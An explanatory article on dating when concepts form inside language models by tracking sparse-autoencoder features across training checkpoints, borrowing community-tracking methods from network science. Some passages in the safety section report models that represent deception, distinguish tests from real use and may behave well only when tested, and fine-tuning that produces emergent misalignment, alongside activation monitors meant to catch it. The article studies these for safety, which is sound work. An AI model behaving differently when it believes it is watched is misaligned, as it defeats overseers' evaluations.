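# Tracking the birth, merging and splitting of internal concepts during model training

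## Features, checkpoints and the question of when a concept forms

Researchers in interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside neural networks, track how a model's internal concepts change during training. They take copies of a language model saved at successive points in training, called checkpoints, and look in each one for internal patterns that stand for concepts. They then try to establish when a pattern first appeared and whether it lasted to the end of training, vanished, split into narrower patterns or merged with others. Network scientists record the same kinds of events in the groups that form within changing networks, and researchers hope that their methods may carry over. The interest is partly scientific and partly about safety, since a developer would like to know, for example, when a model came to represent the fact that someone is testing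 it.

### Why single neurons are poor units of meaning

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has a list of numbers, often thousands long, called activations. Anything the model has computed so far about the token and its context must be encoded in these numbers, because the later layers receive no other input. One can treat each list as a point in a space with one dimension per number.

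Most neurons, meaning the individual numbers in the list, do not stand for a single concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages that browsers send to web servers) and Korean text. Part of the explanation may be superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This works as long as most concepts are absent from most text, because the combinations then seldom interfere.

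Mixed neurons would arise even without such crowding, as a small calculation by Bricken and colleagues shows. Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and reads text containing exactly one of four equally common patterns, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training will tend to produce the neuron with two meanings because it gives the lower loss.

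This is a serious obstacle to working out when a concept formed. A neuron could be active on citations from early in training and on Korean text only much later, so no single date would describe it. Interpretability researchers therefore look for directions in the activation space, which are particular combinations of neurons. In a layer with 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues found 4,096 such directions, which they call features. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a plain-language account of the same work, reports that a human evaluator who did not know which was which rated the features far more interpretable than the neurons.

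Some features are more like concepts than others. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) distinguish token-level features, such as one active mainly on the word "century", from concept-level features, such as one active on both "authentication" and the code "getRole()". Concept-level features are the ones that matter for questions about deception or awareness of being tested.

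### How a sparse autoencoder works

The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the activations of a language model while leaving the language model itself alone. It has two parts. The encoder takes an activation *x* and computes a strength for every feature in its dictionary:

*fᵢ* = max(0, *wᵢ* · *x* + *bᵢ*)

Here *wᵢ* is a list of learned weights and *bᵢ* a learned offset. If the weighted sum comes out negative, the strength is zero and the feature is inactive. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the strengths alone:

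*x̂* = *c* + *f₁d₁* + *f₂d₂* + …

The vector *c* is a constant, and *dᵢ* is the decoder direction of feature *i*, the direction in activation space that the feature adds when it is active. Training adjusts all these quantities to make the following loss small, on average over many tokens:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f₁* + *f₂* + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty proportional to the total feature strength, which favors reconstructing each activation from few features. This form applies when the decoder directions have length one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained a version that multiplies each strength in the second term by the length of its direction. Without this factor, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

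An invented example with three neurons shows the arithmetic. Let the activation be (3.1, 5.2, 1.4), let *c* be zero, and let the encoder output strength 5 for feature A, strength 2 for feature B and zero for everything else. Feature A has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and contributes (3, 4, 0). Feature B has the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8) and contributes (0, 1.2, 1.6). The rebuilt activation is their sum, (3, 5.2, 1.6). It is off by 0.1 in the first place and 0.2 in the third, so the squared error is 0.05. With λ set to 0.01, the penalty on the total strength of 7 is 0.07, and the loss is 0.12.

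Dropping feature B raises the error to 3.41 and lowers the penalty to 0.05, so B is worth keeping. But if the researcher had set λ to 2, the total loss would be 14.05 with B and 13.41 without it, and the same activation from the same model would have no feature B. A concept can be missing from a dictionary because of how someone trained the dictionary, and this possibility complicates every attempt to say when a concept formed.

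The same sensitivity appears in experiments. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes newer designs that replace the penalty on feature strength with other rules. One of them, TopK, keeps only the *K* strongest features for each token. The survey cites a synthetic test in which the experimenters built 128 features into the data, so they knew which ones a dictionary should find. A TopK dictionary recovered 98.4% of them with *K* at 20 and 23.4% with *K* at 50.

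SAEs work on large models. Templeton and colleagues trained three on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The SAEs could miss concepts represented in the remaining variance, which was up to 35% of the total.

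A feature that people can read may not be a mechanism that the model uses. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat readability and use as separate claims that need separate evidence. Even a successful intervention can mislead, and they cite a case in which editing a direction changed the model's answer through a pathway that had been dormant until the edit. Dating a feature therefore establishes only when a readable pattern appeared. Experimenters must also test whether the model was using the pattern at that point.

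### What identifies a feature

A feature is identified only by its index in an SAE's dictionary, and a second SAE trained from scratch will number its features differently. To compare features across time, researchers need a description that does not depend on the index. One such description is the feature's decoder direction. The others come from running every copy of the model over the same reference sample of text.

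Suppose the reference sample has six tokens and feature A's activation profile, the list of its strengths on those tokens, is 5, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0. Its firing set is the tokens on which it is active at all, here the first and fourth. If a feature in a later copy of the model has the profile 4, 0, 0, 3, 0, 0, it has the same firing set and nearly the same profile, even if its decoder direction is completely different. This is possible because the profile and firing set are defined on fixed text, while the decoder direction is defined in the model's internal coordinates, which change during training.

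*Features have life history. And we should care* (Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues, 2026) uses a reference sample of 20,000 token positions and counts a feature as alive only if it is active on at least 0.5% of them, or 100 positions. This rule excludes noise, but it would probably also exclude many concepts that worry safety researchers, such as that of a language model being tested, which ordinary web text seldom mentions. A reference sample for tracking those concepts would need to deliberately include text about them.

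### Checkpoints and the Pythia models

At each training step, the model reads a batch of text and an algorithm slightly adjusts its weights. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model at one step. Developers of well-known model families have often released only the final checkpoint or a handful of them, and this has limited which models researchers can study.

Most of the research uses Pythia, a family of language models that the open research group EleutherAI built for studying training. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with 154 checkpoints each. The checkpoints cover the untrained model, steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and every 1,000th step up to 143,000. By their count, comparable families of the time offered between one and 30 checkpoints. All Pythia models of a given series were trained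 on the same text in the same order, and the developers supply tools that reconstruct each batch. A researcher who finds a change between two checkpoints can therefore look up exactly what text the model was trained on in between.

A feature's formation can only be dated to an interval between two analysed checkpoints, and the width of that interval depends on how many checkpoints the researcher can analyse. Neighbouring late Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2.1 billion tokens at 2.1 million tokens per step. Stecher and colleagues train their SAEs at seven checkpoints, including steps 40,000 and 80,000, so a feature absent at the first of these and present at the second formed within a span of 84 billion tokens. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, use 32 checkpoints and place 20 of them before step 10,000, where they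 expected fast change.

Pythia appeals to researchers partly because it includes small models. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how models learn to tell apart the senses of ambiguous words, covers all 154 checkpoints of a 14-million-parameter Pythia model but only 20 checkpoints of the larger ones. Researchers have kept using Pythia's models well after newer models had surpassed them. *Learning to Read Out* (October 2026) still relies on the 160-million-parameter version.

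The drawback is that many abilities never form in such models. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports an attempt to date the parts of one ability, picking the right label for an item from examples in the prompt. Pythia-1.4B performed at chance at all six checkpoints tested, so the ability could not be dated in that model. The attempt went better with OLMo 2, a newer open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Its 7-billion-parameter model could do the hardest part of the task by 630 billion training tokens, while its 1-billion-parameter model still could not after 4 trillion. If an ability this modest needs a model of several billion parameters, a concept of strategic deception is unlikely to form in Pythia-160M.

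Another advantage of OLMo 2 is that its public checkpoints cover both pretraining, the long first phase on general text, and the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) makes use of this. However, at the end of the middle stage, the developers combined several parallel runs into the final 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models, so the checkpoints do not form a single sequence at that point.

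### What a finished model leaves open

Templeton and colleagues found features in Claude 3 Sonnet related to lying, deception and power-seeking. They warn against reading much into the existence of these features, since representing lies is different from lying. A dictionary of the finished model's features also doesn't show when the deception features formed or what they formed from. They would look the same whether they formed in the first weeks of pretraining, when the model was trained on novels and court reports, or in a late stage that rewarded pleasing answers. Stecher and colleagues make the same point about single snapshots in general, noting that features that formed early and features that formed late can occupy similar positions at the end of training.

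In *Learning to Read Out*, an SAE fitted to the last checkpoint reconstructs that checkpoint well but the early ones badly, so the finished model's dictionary can't be reused for them. If each checkpoint has its own SAE, the same index can refer to different features in different SAEs. Tracking features therefore requires either matching them across the separate SAEs after training or training one dictionary (a crosscoder) on many checkpoints at once.

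*Sparse Features Through Time*, an early attempt to track features across training, was Rogan Inglis's four-week project for BlueDot's AI Alignment course in March 2024. Inglis trained SAEs on checkpoints of Pythia-70M and asked whether features in one checkpoint could be reliably matched to features in another. He found that they could, and that simpler features appeared earlier in training than complex ones. He hoped the method would one day help identify deceptive capabilities in larger models. In September 2025, Ge and colleagues still described the emergence of features during training as largely unexplored, because most work with SAEs had looked at finished models.

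### Why the date might matter for safety

One reason to date a concept's formation is to find its cause. Situational awareness, a model's grasp of its own circumstances, includes the ability to tell a test from ordinary use, and a model with that ability might behave well only when tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that this distinction was already present in the base versions of the Olmo 3 models, before any training as an assistant, and that later fine-tuning sharpened it. A developer who saw only the finished assistant might have searched the fine-tuning data for the distinction's origin, even though it arose before fine-tuning.

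The benefit of dating a concept is less certain within pretraining, even when the date narrows 300 billion tokens to 2 billion. Where developers shuffle their data, one stretch of text looks much like the next, so the date may reflect how much training a concept requires more than any particular document. A date is also not always necessary. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* reports that auditors traced Claude Opus 4.6's spontaneous replies in Russian to malformed fine-tuning data, using a tool that puts activations into words. Developers who can retrain a model can also test a suspected cause. Biderman and colleagues reran the last 7% of training, and separately the last 21%, with most masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones, and the models' scores on a measure of gender bias fell.

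The other reason is to act before behaviour changes. The best evidence that timing can matter comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave dangerously on unrelated questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested models at checkpoints throughout such fine-tuning and found that the misalignment came late. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, it was absent at step 8 of 40, when the model had already learned 93% of the task. Stopping there would have avoided the misalignment and kept most of what the model had learned. However, they found the safe stopping point by testing behaviour, which is slow and could fail if a model recognises that it is being tested.

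Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, looked for the warning in activations instead. Every ten steps, they measured how far a model's activations had drifted along seven directions for traits such as honesty and power-seeking. Their monitor flagged 20 of 24 dangerous runs at or before the change in behaviour. Because this count allows for ties, it doesn't show that the monitor gave advance warning in all 20 runs, but it does suggest that activations can reveal the change at least as early as the model's answers.

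That monitor depends on a list of traits chosen before training began. A dictionary of features doesn't require such a list, so in principle it could reveal a new pattern that nobody had thought to look for. But someone must decide, at every checkpoint, which features are new and which are old ones that have moved.

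## How changing communities are tracked in networks

Network scientists have faced the same decision about groups of people since at least 2004. Circles of friends and teams of co-authors gain and lose members, so researchers who track them need a rule for when a group is still the same group. Many such rules have been proposed, and two of them can produce very different histories from the same data.

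### Dynamic networks and dynamic communities

A network consists of nodes, such as people, and edges that link pairs of nodes, such as the phone calls between them. In a dynamic network, nodes and edges can appear and disappear. *Community Discovery in Dynamic Networks* (Rossetti and Cazabet, 2017) distinguishes two ways to record these changes. A temporal network stores a start time and an end time for every node and edge. A snapshot network is an ordered series of ordinary networks, each showing one moment or combining the contacts from one period. A series of checkpoints resembles a snapshot network.

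A community is a group of nodes more densely linked to one another than to the rest of the network. Researchers have turned this idea into many exact definitions, which pick out different groups in the same network. To add time, Rossetti and Cazabet define a dynamic community as a set of pairs, each consisting of a node *v* and the periods *P* during which it belongs:

*DC* = {(*v₁*, *P₁*), (*v₂*, *P₂*), …, (*vₙ*, *Pₙ*)}

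A member can leave and return, so one node may have several periods. Nothing in the definition limits how far the membership may change.

Some communities even seem to last longer because their members change. Palla, Barabási and Vicsek (2007), in *Quantifying social group evolution*, followed communities among 30,000 authors of physics papers over 142 months and among 4 million mobile phone customers over a year. To compare a community's members at two times, *A* and *B*, they divided the number of people in both sets by the number in at least one:

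*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

This ratio, the Jaccard overlap, is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with no common members. Small communities lived longest when the overlap between consecutive steps was close to 1, and large ones when it was lower. A large community could outlast nearly all of its original members, as a school does. Comparing only its first and last member lists would suggest that it had died, so most trackers compare consecutive snapshots.

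### Events and life cycles

Palla and colleagues listed six events that can happen to a community. A birth is its first appearance, and a death is its disappearance. In growth it gains members, and in contraction it loses them. In a merge, two or more communities become one, and in a split, one becomes two or more. Researchers sometimes add a seventh event, continue, for a community that stays unchanged from one step to the next. In 2014, Cazabet and Amblard proposed an eighth, resurgence, for a community that vanishes and later returns unchanged, as a seasonal group might. A tracker that doesn't allow for resurgence would record the return as a birth.

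These names can be applied in more than one way. If a community of 500 people absorbs one of five, a tracker can end the small community and continue the large one, or it can end both and start a new one. Ending both is simpler, but it means that a community of 500 ends because five people joined it. Rossetti and Cazabet point out that this approach disrupts the continuity of the record.

Rossetti and Cazabet describe a community's life cycle, meaning its whole history, as a directed acyclic graph. This is a diagram of points and arrows in which no path leads back to where it started. Each point is an event, and each arrow leads from one event to the next. The graph begins with the births of the community and any others that later merged into it, and ends with the deaths of the community and any others that split off from it.

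*GED* (Bródka, Saganowski and Kazienko, 2012) gives an example with eight time windows. A group forms in the second window, grows in the third and splits in the fourth. The two parts merge with another group in the seventh window, and the combined group dissolves in the eighth. This life cycle has one death but two births, because the group that joined late had its own birth.

One can also draw each community at each time step as a point, with an arrow to every community that continues it at the next step. Cazabet and Rossetti (2019), in *Challenges in Community Discovery on Temporal Networks*, call this an event graph and identify events by counting arrows. A community is born if it has no incoming arrows and dies if it has no outgoing ones. Several incoming arrows mean a merge, and several outgoing arrows mean a split. In real graphs these events often overlap, because a community that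 receives part of a split community may also receive parts of others.

Building the event graph requires deciding which later communities continue which earlier ones. Cazabet and Rossetti illustrate the difficulty with the puzzle of the ship of Theseus. Suppose a community replaces its original members one at a time until none are left, and the original members then form a community of their own. A tracker that compares only neighbouring snapshots will treat the community of new members as the continuation of the original. A tracker that also compares distant snapshots may instead match the original to the community of reunited members. The data don't show which is right, so the researcher has to choose according to the purpose of the tracking.

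### Three families of methods

Rossetti and Cazabet sort the methods by how much the past and the future may influence the communities found at a given time.

The simplest approach is to detect communities in each snapshot separately and match them afterwards. Training a separate SAE on every checkpoint and then matching the features takes the same approach. Researchers can use any existing detection algorithm, process all the snapshots in parallel and get communities that fit each snapshot as well as possible. However, detection is unstable. Rossetti and Cazabet describe an experiment by Aynaud and Guillaume on a co-authorship network with 9,377 nodes and 24,107 edges. Removing one node led to roughly 500, 2,000 or 3,000 changes of membership, depending on which of three standard algorithms they used. Many different divisions of a network score almost equally well, so a tiny change in the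 data can make the algorithm switch from one to another. A tracker that compares the results before and after would then record many community changes in a network that had barely changed.

Methods in another family reduce this instability by letting each division depend on the previous one. Some of them look for the division that minimises a combined cost:

*c* = α·*CS* + (1 − α)·*CT*

Here *CS* measures how badly the division fits the current snapshot, *CT* measures how much it differs from the previous division, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that the researcher chooses. Other methods start the search from the previous division or update only the communities near edges that have changed, which also saves time. However, the snapshots can no longer be processed in parallel, and small errors can accumulate until the communities are far from what a fresh search would find. If α is low,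 departing from the previous division may also add more to the total than ignoring a real split would, so the tracker will record the split late or not at all.

The remaining methods detect communities over all times at once. One technique joins the snapshots into a single large network, adding an edge from each node to its copy in the next snapshot, and runs an ordinary detection algorithm on the result. The communities it finds extend across time, so they don't need to be matched between snapshots, and changes too slow to notice between two snapshots may become visible. Among the tools for studying models, the closest counterpart is a crosscoder, a single dictionary trained on several checkpoints. But many of these methods fix the number of communities in advance or cannot represent merges and splits. They also have to be rerun whenever a new snapshot arrives, which can change the communities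 found at earlier times, so they are better suited to analyzing a complete series of snapshots than to monitoring a network as it changes.

### Matching by Jaccard overlap

Methods that detect communities in each snapshot and then match them across snapshots need a matching rule. Palla and colleagues merged each pair of consecutive snapshots into one network, detected communities in it, and matched old and new communities that fell inside the same joint community, starting with the pair that overlapped most. This works because they used clique percolation, which builds communities from small groups of nodes that are all linked to one another. Adding edges can enlarge or join these communities but never break them up, so every old or new community lies inside exactly one joint community. Most other detection algorithms don't guarantee this.

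Greene, Doyle and Cunningham (2010), in *Tracking the evolution of communities in dynamic social networks*, proposed a rule that works with any detection algorithm. Greene, Doyle and Cunningham's extended report of 2011 sets out the procedure:

1. Detect communities in the first snapshot and open a timeline for each of them.
2. Detect communities in the next snapshot and compute the Jaccard overlap between each of them and the most recent member set on every timeline.
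3. Match every pair whose overlap exceeds a threshold θ.
4. Record a birth for a new community with no match, a merge for one that matches several timelines, and a split for a timeline that matches several new communities.
5. Record a death once a timeline has gone without a match for *d* consecutive snapshots.

In their experiments, Greene and colleagues set *d* to 3 and tried values of θ from 0.1 to 0.5. They suggest recording growth or contraction when a matched community's size changes by more than about 10%. A timeline stays open while it has no match, so a community can be missing from one or two snapshots and still be recognized when it returns, but the method can't confirm a death until *d* snapshots have passed.

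The choice of θ can determine whether a tracker records a split. Suppose a community of 100 nodes divides into groups of 60 and 40, and nobody joins or leaves. The larger group shares 60 nodes with the old community, and the two sets together contain 100, so their Jaccard overlap is 0.6. For the smaller group, it is 0.4. With θ at 0.5, only the larger group matches, so the tracker records that the old community shrank and an unrelated one was born. With θ at 0.3, both groups match, and the tracker records a split.

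The same problem arises whenever communities don't share members. Two new communities can't both have an overlap above 0.5 with the same old one, because each would need more than half of the old members. A tracker with θ at 0.5 or higher therefore can't detect splits or, by the same reasoning, merges. If the 100 nodes had divided evenly, both overlaps would have been exactly 0.5, and a tracker with θ at 0.5 would have recorded two births and, three snapshots later, a death. To detect a split into three equal parts, θ has to be below one third. This limit doesn't apply to communities that share members, but a high threshold still favours detecting births and deaths over splits and merges.

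Containment is the share of one set's members that also belong to another. In the 60/40 example, it shows that both groups descend from the old community, whatever the value of θ. Every node in each group came from that community, so both have a containment of 1.0. *Cross-Community Dynamics in Science* (2010), a study of how research fields influence one another, matches communities by Jaccard overlap but uses a ratio of this kind to find their important ancestors and descendants. However, containment doesn't measure how much of the old community survived. Two nodes that leave together would also have a containment of 1.0, although their Jaccard overlap with the old community is only 0.02.

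Ordinary turnover also lowers the Jaccard overlap. If a community keeps its size but replaces a share *p* of its members, the overlap is (1 − *p*)/(1 + *p*). Replacing 20% of the members lowers it to 0.67, and replacing half lowers it to 0.33. The right threshold therefore depends on how fast the communities change. *A Comparative Study of Different Approaches for Tracking Communities* (2019) estimates it from the data by fitting two bell curves to the distribution of overlaps and setting the threshold where the curves cross. This gave 0.15 to 0.2 for DBLP, a network of computer science publications, and 0.4 to 0.6 for the more stable AS network. Neither network's threshold would have suited the other, and there is even less reason to expect a threshold from social networks to suit the features of a language model.

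### Rules that look in both directions

Some trackers avoid the blind spot for splits by testing several conditions at once. Asur, Parthasarathy and Ucar (2007), in *An event-based framework for characterizing the evolutionary behavior of interaction graphs*, defined events in this way. Failla, Cazabet and colleagues (2024), in *Describing group evolution in temporal data using multi-faceted events*, write out the conditions under which old communities *A* and *B* merge into a new community *C*:

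- |(*A* ∪ *B*) ∩ *C*| / max(|*A* ∪ *B*|, |*C*|) > τ
- |*A* ∩ *C*| > |*A*| / 2
- |*B* ∩ *C*| > |*B*| / 2

*C* must largely match *A* and *B* combined, and more than half of each old community must end up in *C*. A split must meet the same conditions with time reversed. The threshold τ is usually set to 30% or 50%. In the 60/40 example, the two new groups combined are identical to the old community, so the first ratio is 1, and all the members of each new group come from the old community. The tracker therefore records a split at either threshold.

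The other definitions are much stricter. As Bródka and colleagues describe them, a community continues only if its membership is exactly the same at the next step, and it counts as new only if none of its nodes were in the network before. On a fixed reference sample, where every token is present at every checkpoint, this rule for new communities would never record the birth of a feature. Bródka and colleagues applied the definitions to 20 months of email between 5,845 addresses at Wrocław University of Technology and found 1,526 events, including 703 merges, 686 splits and only 18 births. In 128 cases the events contradicted one another, for instance when a group was recorded as both continuing unchanged and merging with another.

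Their own method, GED (short for group evolution discovery), measures how far each of two groups is included in the other. The inclusion of group *G₁* in group *G₂* is the product of two shares:

*I*(*G₁*, *G₂*) = (|*G₁* ∩ *G₂*| / |*G₁*|) × (importance of *G₁* ∩ *G₂* / importance of *G₁*)

The left-hand share is containment. The right-hand share adds up the members' centrality within *G₁*, using a score that is high for people with strong links from other central people. If all members are equally central, the inclusion of the old community of 100 is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 in the new group of 60 and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 in the group of 40. If the group of 40 contained the most central members, with 80% of the total centrality, inclusion would be 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 in the larger group and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 in the smaller one, making the smaller group the closer match.

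GED compares the inclusion of the old group in the new one with a threshold α, and the inclusion of the new group in the old one with a threshold β. If both inclusions meet their thresholds, the group has continued, shrunk or grown, depending on its size. If only the new group's inclusion in the old one meets its threshold and the new group is no larger, the event is a split if the old group has other successors and shrinking if it has none. If only the old group's inclusion in the new one meets its threshold and the new group is no smaller, the event is a merge if the new group has other predecessors and growth if it has none. A new group counts as a birth if both inclusions are below 10% for every old group, and an old group counts as a death if both are below 10% for every new group. With α and β at 50%, the 60/40 example counts as a split, because each new group lies entirely within the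 old one.

That result depends on reading the rules as their inventors presumably meant them. As printed in the 2012 paper, the conditions classify an event as a split only if the *new* group has several predecessors, so a literal reading would turn the example into two contractions. *Predicting Group Evolution in the Social Network* (2012) restates the contraction condition to depend on the old group's successors.

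Bródka and colleagues recommend setting α and β between 50% and 100%. Within this range, their email data produced these counts:

| α | β | Births | Deaths | Splits | Merges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 122 | 186 | 517 | 398 |
| 50% | 100% | 122 | 186 | 261 | 422 |
| 100% | 50% | 122 | 186 | 549 | 185 |
| 100% | 100% | 122 | 186 | 257 | 173 |

One choice of thresholds gives three times as many splits as merges, and another gives more merges than splits. A small change at lower settings can matter just as much. *Analysis of group evolution prediction in complex networks* (2017) applies GED to a set of online messages. With α at 10%, raising β from 10% to 20% reduces the splits from 217 to 82 and increases the merges from 164 to 222.

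The births and deaths in the table stay constant only because they have a separate threshold, which Bródka and colleagues fixed at 10% based on average group size and intuition. Both counts depend heavily on the detection algorithm. When the researchers replaced clique percolation with the Louvain algorithm, which puts each person in exactly one group, GED found 39 births instead of 122 and 23 deaths instead of 186. The time window also affects the counts. The researchers attribute part of the excess of deaths over births under clique percolation to the final window, which fell in the summer holidays, when people sent little email.

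### Testing trackers on planted events

Bródka and colleagues conclude that GED is more accurate than the method of Asur and colleagues, but nobody knows the true history of the groups in those emails. Finding more events is evidence of accuracy only if the events are real. *A Method for Group Extraction and Analysis in Multilayer Social Networks* (2016) uses a different criterion, how well a classifier can predict a group's next event from its past. The best results came with α at 80% and β between 70% and 90%. Predictable events are useful, but predictability doesn't show that the events are real, because a tracker's mistakes could be predictable too.

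For a direct test, researchers build synthetic networks in which they decide the history themselves. Greene and colleagues generated networks of 15,000 nodes over ten snapshots and moved 20% of the memberships at random at each step to imitate ordinary turnover. They then planted events of four types in separate networks:

- 40 births and 40 deaths per step
- 40 splits and 40 merges per step
- 40 communities that grew or shrank by a quarter
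- communities that disappeared temporarily, with 10% of the original ones hidden at each step

They scored the tracker with normalised mutual information, which measures agreement between two groupings and equals 1 when the groupings are identical. For comparison, they also detected communities without using time, in a single network made of all the edges so far.

Low thresholds did best in most of these tests. In the networks with clearly separated communities, θ at 0.1 recovered the planted communities almost perfectly when they grew, shrank or temporarily disappeared. When Greene and colleagues raised the turnover to 30% or more per step, θ at 0.5 gave worse results than ignoring time, while θ at 0.1 still worked almost perfectly and deteriorated only slightly at 50%. By the turnover formula, the expected overlap at 30% turnover is 0.54, so a small detection error can push it below 0.5.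 The expected overlap falls to 0.43 at 40% turnover and 0.33 at 50%, which is still far above 0.1. Stricter thresholds worked well in networks that changed little and where every node belonged to three communities. These networks are closer to the case of features, since one token can activate many features.

Greene and colleagues planted births, merges and splits, but scored the tracker on which nodes it grouped together, not on how many of those events it found. The scores are therefore weaker evidence about events than about membership. A tracker could record a split into groups of 60 and 40 as a contraction and a birth, and still get nearly all the memberships right. Anyone relying on a tracker to date births would need to count the planted births it found and missed, and the false births it reported.

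Later generators, such as Rossetti's RDyn, produce slowly changing networks in which the researcher can set how often communities merge or split. Cazabet and Rossetti warn that researchers don't yet know how closely such networks resemble real ones. Some methods also have features that don't work on synthetic data. *Modularity-based approach for tracking communities in dynamic social networks* (2023) compares several trackers and mentions one that normally sets its threshold automatically from the text attached to the network. The synthetic networks had no text, so the threshold had to be set another way.

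### Graded events and stable cores

Failla and colleagues argue that fixed thresholds are part of the problem, since a high one creates many false births and deaths and a low one links communities that have little to do with each other. They replace the yes-or-no events with scores. Looking forward from an old community, they calculate three quantities between 0 and 1. Unicity, *U*, is the gap between the shares that go to its two largest successors. Identity, *I*, is high when the successors consist mainly of its former members. Outflow, *O*, is the share of members who have left the network. Two of the resulting scores are:

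split = (1 − *U*) × *I* × (1 − *O*)

continuation = *U* × *I* × (1 − *O*)

In the 60/40 example, *U* is 0.2, *I* is 1 and *O* is 0, so the event scores 0.8 as a split and 0.2 as a continuation. If the community had divided 95/5, it would score 0.1 as a split and 0.9 as a continuation. Looking back from a new group gives separate scores, which are useful because a community can split without either part looking like an ordinary birth.

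The scores also reveal doubtful labels. Failla and colleagues applied the rule of Greene and colleagues, with θ set to 0.1, to face-to-face contacts in a hospital. The rule labelled one group as growing, but the group's graded score for growth was 0.01. Its highest score, 0.34, was for reorganisation, meaning that the group consisted of small parts of several earlier ones. The scoring method has only been developed for groups that don't share members, so it would need further work to handle overlapping sets.

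Grading doesn't make a history reliable when the groups themselves are unstable. Failla and colleagues measured stability as the average continuation score. With one snapshot per day, the score was 0.78 for contacts in a primary school, where the groups matched the school classes, and 0.14 for the hospital. With one snapshot per hour, the school's score fell to 0.46. They concluded that all the frameworks they compared seem bound to fail at identifying events among unstable groups.

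One remedy is to run the detection algorithm many times on the same snapshot and track only the nodes that it keeps grouping together. Rossetti and Cazabet report that these stable cores are easier to follow than the full communities. The repeated runs also show how much the groups vary when the network has not changed. Researchers can use this variation as a baseline to judge whether a difference between two snapshots is larger than the algorithm alone would produce.

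## What counts as a community inside a model

Tracking communities over time requires recognising the same node at different times. This is easy with phone customers and authors, who keep their identities while their groups change. In a language model, the nodes could be the tokens of a fixed reference sample, the features of a dictionary, or the model's neurons. This choice determines what counts as a birth or a split, so the same change in a model can be a split under one choice and no event under another.

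### Tokens as nodes

Suppose a researcher runs every checkpoint over the same reference sample and treats each token in it as a node. Each feature's firing set, the tokens it fires on, is then a community. The nodes stay the same across checkpoints because the text is fixed, and the researcher needs no detection algorithm because the SAE has already produced the sets. Communities can also overlap without difficulty. The SAEs of Stecher and colleagues keep the 32 strongest features for each token, so a token can belong to up to 32 communities.

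A birth occurs when a firing set matches none at the previous checkpoint. Its tokens were already in the data, but no feature singled them out. In a split, the tokens of one firing set divide among several. For example, a feature might be active on 100 tokens from passages about tests of any kind. If one feature at the next checkpoint is active on the 60 tokens about school exams and another on the 40 about software tests, the firing set has split the way a community of 100 people divides into groups of 60 and 40.

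Firing sets also fit the idea of a community as a densely linked group, at least in theory. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) describes a graph that links two pieces of data if they share at least one feature. Every firing set then forms a clique, a group whose members are all linked to one another. The cliques stand out only if there are few links between them. In experiments on artificial data, an SAE clearly recovered the features only when their co-occurrence stayed below a certain level.

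Real dictionaries contain features that are active on a large share of tokens. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) calls a feature high-frequency if this share is above 10%. Such features aren't necessarily errors. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) sorts them into classes, including some that track a token's position in its sentence or paragraph and some that promote or suppress next tokens beginning with a particular character.

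Features active on most tokens make poor communities. A feature active on 90% of tokens links 81% of all pairs of tokens, which hides smaller groups. Such features can also produce false matches. If two unrelated features are each active on a share *p* of the tokens, their expected Jaccard overlap is about *p*/(2 − *p*). This is 0.005 for features active on 1% of tokens, 0.05 at 10% and 0.82 at 90%, so a tracker with a match threshold of 0.5 would match almost any two features as common as the last pair.

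Containment has a similar weakness, because a feature that fires on many inputs will, by chance, cover some of the inputs on which unrelated features fire. Stecher and colleagues examined a feature for sentence openers such as "Although" and "Despite" that had seven other broad features nested under it. They judged only three of the seven to be real specialisations.

Another hard case is a concept that no single feature covers. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reports that each feature corresponded to at most one concept, while each concept was distributed across many features. Suppose a concept applies to 100 tokens and five features each cover a different 20 of them. Each feature's firing set then overlaps the concept's tokens by at most 0.2. If the five features form at five different checkpoints, the tracker will record five births but not the birth of the concept itself.

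One way around this is to group passages by all the features active on them. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) linked each prompt to the prompts with the most similar feature activations, ran a community detection algorithm and compared the resulting groups with the prompts' languages. Agreement was 0.315 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, against 0.130 and 0.118 for two standard clustering methods. However, language is a far more obvious property of a text than whether it describes a test of an AI system.

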